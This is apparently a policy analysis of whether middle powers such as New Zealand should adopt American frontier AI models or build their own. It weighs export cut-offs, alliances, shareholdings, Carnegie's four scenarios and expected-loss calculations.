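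Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use such a threat only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. After Japan restricted exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies developed some substitutes. China had more success with rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. It restricted exports twice in 2025 and won American concessions after the second round. The difference seems to be how long it takes to develop a replacement. By that standard, ASML's position is strong, since its rivals have failed for decades to build a comparable machine.

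A country can also lose this kind of leverage when its companies are sold to foreign buyers. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such sales, though founders and investors may avoid a country where they can't sell to the highest bidder.

A country that doesn't control a bottleneck has much less to bargain with. Stanford FSI lists critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as possible substitutes. Forethought argues that heavy adoption is itself a form of leverage, because losing a big customer would hurt the supplier. New Zealand is too small for that to work. AI subscriptions for half its workers, as in the earlier example, would cost about $360 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized second-quarter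 revenue. The EU's market is large enough if its members act together.

Leicht suggests a longer-term approach, in which a country makes itself useful to the companies with the best models. AI may design a new drug, for example, but someone still has to test it on patients and manufacture it, and a country could do this quickly and well. Singapore already presents itself as a place to test AI at scale. A small country could build up such a niche, but other countries could probably take over the work if the United States cut that country off.

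### Shares in AI companies

Forethought also proposes that governments buy shares in frontier companies once they are listed, in return for guarantees of access. Shares protect better against high prices than against a ban. If AI companies keep a large part of the gains from AI, their foreign shareholders will get some of the money back.

To offset a price rise fully, a country would have to own the same share of a company's profits as it contributes to the company's revenue. If New Zealand's whole bill went to Anthropic, that share would be about 0.8%. At Anthropic's expected stock-market value of about $1.9 trillion, the stake would cost nearly $15 billion, almost 6% of New Zealand's GDP. The country could sell the stake later, but its public finances would suffer if the price collapsed as technology shares did after 2000. A national pension or wealth fund can get some of the same protection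 through an ordinary global share fund.

Owning part of an AI company does not guarantee access to its models. The state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar both invested in Anthropic in 2025, and both countries lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else. A larger stake with formal rights might give a government more influence over the company's board, but it still wouldn't override an export order. An agreement that gave a foreign government special access would also invite an American national security review before the sale closed.

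### Alliances short of a joint model

Countries can share the cost of reducing their dependence without attempting a joint frontier project. Canada and Germany have the clearest recent agreement. Their ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The declaration was the first product of a digital alliance that the two countries had formed in December. That earlier agreement promised a joint call for proposals on quantum technology.

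The agreement has produced few practical results on AI so far. *Stronger together*, an article on a German public information site, still describes joint investment in computing capacity as a plan. Germany also arranged to be guest country at a large Canadian AI conference in September, which may help companies find partners but doesn't provide an AI model.

The private sector has moved faster. On 24 April 2026, Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which sell to similar kinds of customers, announced that they would combine. The companies of Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, committed €500 million in financing (Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026)). heise online's *AI Collaboration* describes the deal as a takeover by Cohere, while Fortune (2026) presents it as middle powers pooling their resources.

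The merged company would give German ministries a supplier outside the United States and China, with more money and customers than Aleph Alpha had alone. Half a billion euros is about 0.1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier model would cost, so the company is more likely to be a dependable second choice than a rival to Anthropic. It would still need American chips.

Alliances of this kind are hard to hold together. Stanford FSI expects that in any attempt to build an alternative to American and Chinese technology, some members would leave the cost to others, and the United States would make separate deals with individual members, as with a joint frontier project. Joint purchasing has lower stakes and would be easier to start. Suppliers would have more reason to agree to shared technical standards and emergency terms if several governments asked for them than if New Zealand asked alone.

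Countries that shared a fallback could split the cost of the engineers who prepare the model and the tests that check it, but not the cost of the chips. In a general cut-off every country would need its chips at the same time, so five countries would still have to buy five sets. If each of the five needed the system in the example and they split the $13 million for staff and tests equally, the yearly cost per country would fall from $42 million to about $32 million.

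## Under what conditions does adopting beat building?

Adopting is clearly better than building if foreign suppliers keep selling reliably, or if the substitutes stay only slightly behind the best models. A small gap also means that stored models, second suppliers and alliances protect a country better. If supply is unreliable and the gap is wide, a large group of countries has a reason to build, but a small country acting alone still couldn't recover the cost.

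### What each position assumes

Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, make the case for adopting in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). They argue that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier models, but can compete and even lead in adapting those models to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers have working institutions and industries for AI to improve.

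This argument depends on access to foreign models, which Leicht and Ball don't take for granted. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published their paper, lists four questions it raises. The first is how to guarantee access. The others are how to reshape the public sector, which economic bottlenecks a country could occupy, and how to support citizens if income moves from wages to capital and from their own country to the countries that build AI.

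Three days earlier, Leicht had co-written a much gloomier article, *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026). It argues that countries behind the frontier could once adopt a new technology gradually and catch up, but that AI may lock them out. More computing power produces better models, which attract more users, whose payments buy more computing power. The United States and China have 90% of the world's computing power and employ 70% of the top machine learning researchers. Other countries can't stockpile AI as they stockpile oil, because a hosted model needs its provider's computers for every answer. They could store open weights, but these quickly become outdated.

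Even so, Winter-Levy and Leicht don't tell most countries to build. They describe three ways a country can keep access to frontier models: align closely with one great power, as Britain has; deal with both, as Malaysia does; or try to build its own, as France says it is doing. They warn that an underfunded attempt to build could strand a country in "an unprofitable second tier", and that no country should choose a path that rules out importing frontier models. The two papers recommend much the same policy, though one focuses on what a country gains if it works and the other on what happens if it fails.

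Forethought suggests that merely having access to AI might keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely, under two conditions. First, AI companies would have to keep only a small part of the gains, as most innovators have in the past. Second, most of the factories, skilled people and trusted brands that AI needs to create value would have to be outside the United States. The second condition seems to hold today, since the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. It would fail in the scenario Forethought fears most, in which American superintelligence leaves the rest of the world with about 1% of output.

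Supporters of adoption also disagree about how good the imported models have to be. For most uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping, a near-frontier model is enough if an organisation integrates it well into its work, according to Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks countries may need the very best models. High-frequency trading firms already pay for enormous infrastructure to gain microseconds, and Leicht expects AI to make competition in many other industries nearly as tight. Governments might also need strong models to handle large numbers of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings. These are predictions, and trading is an extreme case because the fastest trader can take the whole profit, whereas a slightly better accountant doesn't win all the clients.

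In making the case for building, Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries that adopt American or Chinese AI become dependent on suppliers that can exploit them, while countries that hold back to stay independent become weaker. The joint project they propose is meant to avoid both problems.

### How Leicht's view changed during 2026

In February, Leicht thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that middle powers could develop frontier models, because they lacked the capital, energy, chips and talent. Leicht recommended long-term import agreements and safeguards against three dangers. Competing suppliers would protect a country against price rises, and a mix of data centres in several places would protect it against rationing when computing power was short. A country could prepare for a complete cut-off by keeping some secure infrastructure of its own, where it could fall back on a weaker model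 from an ally, such as Mistral's.

By May, Leicht expected access to become scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI had given their best hacking models only to selected organisations. In Leicht's *Cut Off*, the typical new model goes first to American security agencies, then to trusted American firms and a few foreign ones, then to vetted customers, and reaches everyone else months later. A chip shortage could also delay access, even without a ban, because each new user takes up computing power that someone else wants. Leicht still thought middle powers couldn't build frontier models, but now wanted them to keep some ability to build.

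The suspension of Fable 5 followed a month later. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argued that a country needs its own frontier model if both the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and nobody can rely on the United States to share them. Leicht told Reed that a country that wants to be "certain" of not losing out has no other option.

Leicht's estimate of the danger had changed by June. The February essay treated frontier development as out of reach, whereas the June essay described how a determined group of governments might manage it. But Leicht still wanted allies to make themselves useful to an American-led supply chain, and expected no government to pay for the alternative. *The Moonshot* shows what would follow from two premises that Leicht takes seriously but doesn't treat as established.

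In February Leicht valued a weaker allied model as a fallback after a cut-off, but *The Moonshot* dismisses such models as an answer to a closed frontier. Both positions can be right over different periods, because a weaker model could keep public services running for three months but couldn't keep a country's industries competitive for ten years.

By October, Leicht was again writing about cooperation with American companies. A later essay, "Alliance Engine", dropped Leicht's earlier doubts about Europe's plans for industrial AI and proposed combining European factory data and engineering knowledge with American models. This account comes from a hostile critic, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who called the proposal a recipe for "further capture" by American firms in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). A month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’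 is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra objected that some advocates want Europe to offer almost anything for access, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. This is a fair criticism of most comparisons between adopting and building, which count the cost of a national model in detail but leave out the cost of the favours a country grants to keep its supplier friendly.

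### Four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, published a framework in October 2026 that turns this disagreement into questions about how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. The answers give four scenarios.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What a middle power would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use cheap models more widely and deeply than its rivals |
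| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise firms and public services quickly, since its rivals have equally good tools |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargain for a place among the favoured customers |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs, and trade it for access |

The four names and the strategy for Chokepoint World come from the framework. The strategies in the other three rows are inferences from the two variables.

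In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy. These developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers and keep their methods secret, while the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has both a reason to restrict the best models and the power to do so. Winter-Levy sees an early sign of this in the case of Mythos. Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, and less than two weeks later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreigner.

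A joint frontier project is hard to justify in any of the four scenarios. If the premium is small, nobody needs one. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the members need the project most but are least likely to succeed, because the frontier advances quickly while they try to catch up. The project has its best chance in Tiered Access, where a newcomer has time to catch up and a finished model stays useful for longer.

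Winter-Levy warns that the speed of progress and the size of the lead are linked, since heavy spending on computing could increase both. The world could also move from one scenario to another. Waiting for certainty is also risky. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how much they would matter.

The framework leaves out how useful AI is to armed forces compared with businesses. Leicht had included this a year earlier in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), along with the supply of chips and the gap between the best models and their followers. Military usefulness matters because a government may restrict a model that helps attackers a great deal even if it barely helps accountants, as happened with the June ban.

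Carnegie's questions help a country decide whether it needs a frontier model. To help it decide whether it could afford one, *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures, which depend on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital a new developer needs. In "Generic AI", many companies make similar models cheaply, as drug companies do after a patent expires. In "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as oil, but only huge companies can afford to produce them. In "Big AI", models stay distinct and are enormously expensive to develop. "Specialized Frontiers" is the most favourable future for small builders, because models differ by field and cost little to develop. New Zealand, for example, could build the best model for dairy farming and import the rest.

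In late 2026 progress is fast, but the advantage of a frontier model depends on the task. The best open-weight model nearly matches a leading closed one at command-line work but scores less than half as high on rebuilding whole programs. A country can therefore be in Transform or Die when it sorts tax letters and close to Chokepoint World when it defends its power grid. Stanford FSI reports that many national plans don't distinguish uses that need a frontier model from those where a "good enough" one will do. A government that listed which uses need a frontier model would know how much of its economy could be hurt by losing access to one.

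### Whether a lead of a few months compounds

If the United States gets each new model three months before other countries, the damage to them depends on what it can do in those months. Leicht told Reed that a company with the better model designs a better product, tests it sooner, feeds the results back into the model and starts again. Its product is "always better by a few months", which Leicht thinks becomes a large advantage if the world moves fast enough.

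A constant lead in time doesn't produce a growing gap in quality, though. If products improve by 2% a year, a company that is three months late is always about 0.5% behind. At 30% a year it is always about 6% behind, and at 100% about 16%. Faster progress makes the same delay matter more, but the gap widens over time only if the leader improves at a faster rate than the follower. If the leader improved by 30% a year and the follower by 25%, the follower would be almost a third behind after ten years.

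A lead could produce such a difference in several ways. AI agents already do much of the coding in frontier labs, so a lab with better private agents may improve its next model faster than its rivals can. Patents can also turn a short lead into a long one, because the first company to file can exclude others for up to 20 years, even if they make the same discovery a week later.

Leicht also gives the main reply to this argument. If a factory needs 24 months to start making a new material, it may hardly matter who discovered the material three months earlier. Both companies have to wait for production, so the one that discovered it first keeps its three-month lead, but the lead is worth less because the cycle of building and testing is slower. Suppose each cycle makes a product 5% better. With a 24-month cycle, a three-month lead is worth an eighth of a cycle, or about 0.6%. When automated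 factories cut the cycle to three months, the same lead is worth the full 5%.

Slow production also gives adopters a way to overtake builders. Suppose an American company uses a new model to discover a material in January 2027 and needs 24 months to bring it to market, so it starts selling in January 2029. A Korean rival gets the same model in April 2027 but needs only 18 months, so it starts selling in October 2028. A country that is good at building factories or running medical trials can make up for getting the model late. This is a reason to invest in these abilities, and perhaps to speed up permits.

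The reply is weaker for software and finance, which have no factories to slow the leader down. It is also weaker for cybersecurity, where an attacker can use a new model on the day it gets one, and for drug development, where companies usually apply for patents before the long clinical trials begin. A country whose companies discover a drug later therefore can't catch up during the trials. Its patients could still buy the drug, but its companies couldn't make it without a licence.

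So far there is little sign that frontier models' lead over open-weight models is growing. In July 2025, the leading open-weight developers were about half a year behind, according to AI Frontiers. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on Raschka's index. The two figures come from different methods, and models now improve more in three months than they did in 2025, so the gap in ability may not have shrunk. Public comparisons also leave out the stronger models that companies haven't released.

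### The expected cost of losing access

A rough calculation shows how much a country should pay to avoid a cut-off:

expected yearly loss = GDP × gain from AI as a share of GDP × yearly chance of a cut-off × its length in years × share of the gain lost

The table applies this formula, with illustrative inputs, to a country with a GDP of $250 billion, slightly smaller than New Zealand's. The last column shows how far each assumption in the severe case could fall, with the others unchanged, before a share in a joint frontier project stopped being worth its price. That price is $1.25 billion a year, or New Zealand's $5 billion share of Leicht's project spread over four years.

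| Assumption | Mild case | Severe case | A share stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from AI | 1% of GDP ($2.5 billion) | 20% of GDP ($50 billion) | 6.3% of GDP |
| Yearly chance of a cut-off | 10% | 10% | 3.1% |
| Length | 3 months | 1 year | 3.8 months |
| Share of the gain lost | One-fifth | Four-fifths | One-quarter |
| Expected yearly loss | $12.5 million | $4 billion | $1.25 billion |

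In the mild case, the country should adopt foreign models and spend very little on protection. Even the emergency system for public services costs slightly more than the expected loss, at a net $17 million a year. A government might still buy it to keep hospitals and benefit payments going.

In the severe case, the loss is 320 times as large, because the gain is 20 times as big, the cut-off lasts four times as long and the country loses four times as much of the gain. A share in a joint project would then be worth buying if it prevented at least 31% of the loss. The project might never reach the frontier, so even if success removed the danger completely, the members would need to think it had at least a 31% chance of success.

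In both cases, building alone would cost more than the loss it would prevent. Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, but AI is worth only $50 billion a year to this country in the severe case. Even a certain and complete cut-off could not cost the country more than it gains from AI. Building alone could make sense on these grounds only if that gain exceeded half of GDP.

The answer is different for larger economies. The G7 countries other than the United States produce about $21 trillion a year, so their expected loss is about $1 billion in the mild case and $336 billion in the severe one. In the severe case, they could justify spending $125 billion a year on a joint project if they thought it had at least a 37% chance of working. Leicht's two premises amount to the claim that these countries are heading for something like the severe case.

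The 10% chance is a guess, and there is evidence for both a lower and a higher figure. American developers need their foreign customers. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's point that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so even a short ban is expensive for them. But the US government has withheld technology over unrelated disputes. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that in December 2025 it reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over British food safety standards.

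The assumptions also tend to be correlated. A government would be tempted to control a model that adds 20% to GDP, and a country that gained so much from the model would have rebuilt its institutions around it and would need longer to replace it. The expected loss can therefore rise much faster than the gain. The adopting country's government might also reasonably pay more than $4 billion a year for protection, because the loss would come as $40 billion in a single bad year, or 16% of GDP, rather than in even instalments.

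Cheaper precautions can also change the answer. If a good open-weight fallback reduced the share lost from four-fifths to one-fifth, the expected loss would fall from $4 billion to $1 billion, and a stake in the joint project would no longer pay. The fallback would have to serve the whole economy, so it would cost far more than the $42 million a year estimated for essential services alone. It would also work only if open models stayed close to the frontier.

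Building a frontier model could provoke the cut-off it is meant to protect against, since the project needs American chips and coding agents from the start. Even an open model some way behind the frontier might antagonise American companies. Leicht said in the 80,000 Hours interview that they would resent an allied model that left them only four months to sell each new product before a free one undercut it.

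Neither case is a reason to avoid AI. Even in the severe case, the country expects to gain $50 billion a year and lose $4 billion of it to cut-offs, which leaves it $46 billion a year better off than if it held back.

### Whether building takes money and people away from adopting

Leicht's main worry about weaker national models is that governments will protect them. Leicht says a ministry can put a few hundred million into a national champion, hear that everything is going well, and wait another year or two before looking for anything else. The ministry may also favour the champion in public contracts or tax rules. Leicht complains that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings trying to log into a government-approved alternative to Zoom before switching to the phone.

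That kind of protection could easily cost more than the cut-offs it is meant to guard against. Suppose the country in the example made everyone use a national model that delivered 10% less of the gain from AI. The country would lose $250 million a year in the mild case, which is 20 times the expected loss from cut-offs, and $5 billion in the severe case, which is also more than the expected loss. A national model that is kept in reserve, or that competes for customers on equal terms, avoids this cost.

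Building and adopting mostly require different people. Leicht's project needs a few thousand specialists, many of them from American labs. Adoption needs a much larger number of ordinary engineers who understand hospitals, warehouses or tax offices. But the two compete for engineers who can test a model, run it on local machines and train it further on private data. A small country has few such engineers, and a well-funded national laboratory could hire many of them.

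Those engineers might also learn things in the laboratory that help the rest of the economy. *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2004) covers industries in twelve rich countries. Industries behind the world leader caught up faster if they did more research of their own, apparently because research also helps people understand and copy what others have invented. Because the study covers research of all kinds, it supports keeping some technical skill at home, but it doesn't show that a country has to attempt a frontier model to get the benefit.

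The most useful skills for an adopting country are also the cheapest to acquire. Engineers who can test models will notice when a supplier's new version gets worse at Māori or at reading X-rays. Those who can run an open-weight model can operate a fallback, and those who can train it further can adapt it to data that a company doesn't want to send abroad. Training a modest model from scratch, as the Swiss did with Apertus, teaches engineers more and is still fairly cheap. Beyond that, most of the extra money goes on chips, which do little to help a hospital reorganise its appointments.

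Several middle positions depend on this overlap. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that middle powers keep enough capacity to bargain and change suppliers, without trying to supply everything themselves. Silicon Continent expects most of the profits to go to hardware makers and to the firms that apply models, whose main difficulty is organisational. The shared open model it proposes therefore doesn't need to make money.

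Nobody seems to have measured whether national model programmes speed up adoption. Governments could start by recording where engineers go after working on programmes such as SEA-LION or Apertus. If they move to local banks, hospitals and start-ups, the programme is also training people for adoption, but if most of them join the country's AI suppliers in California, the country has paid to train those companies' staff.
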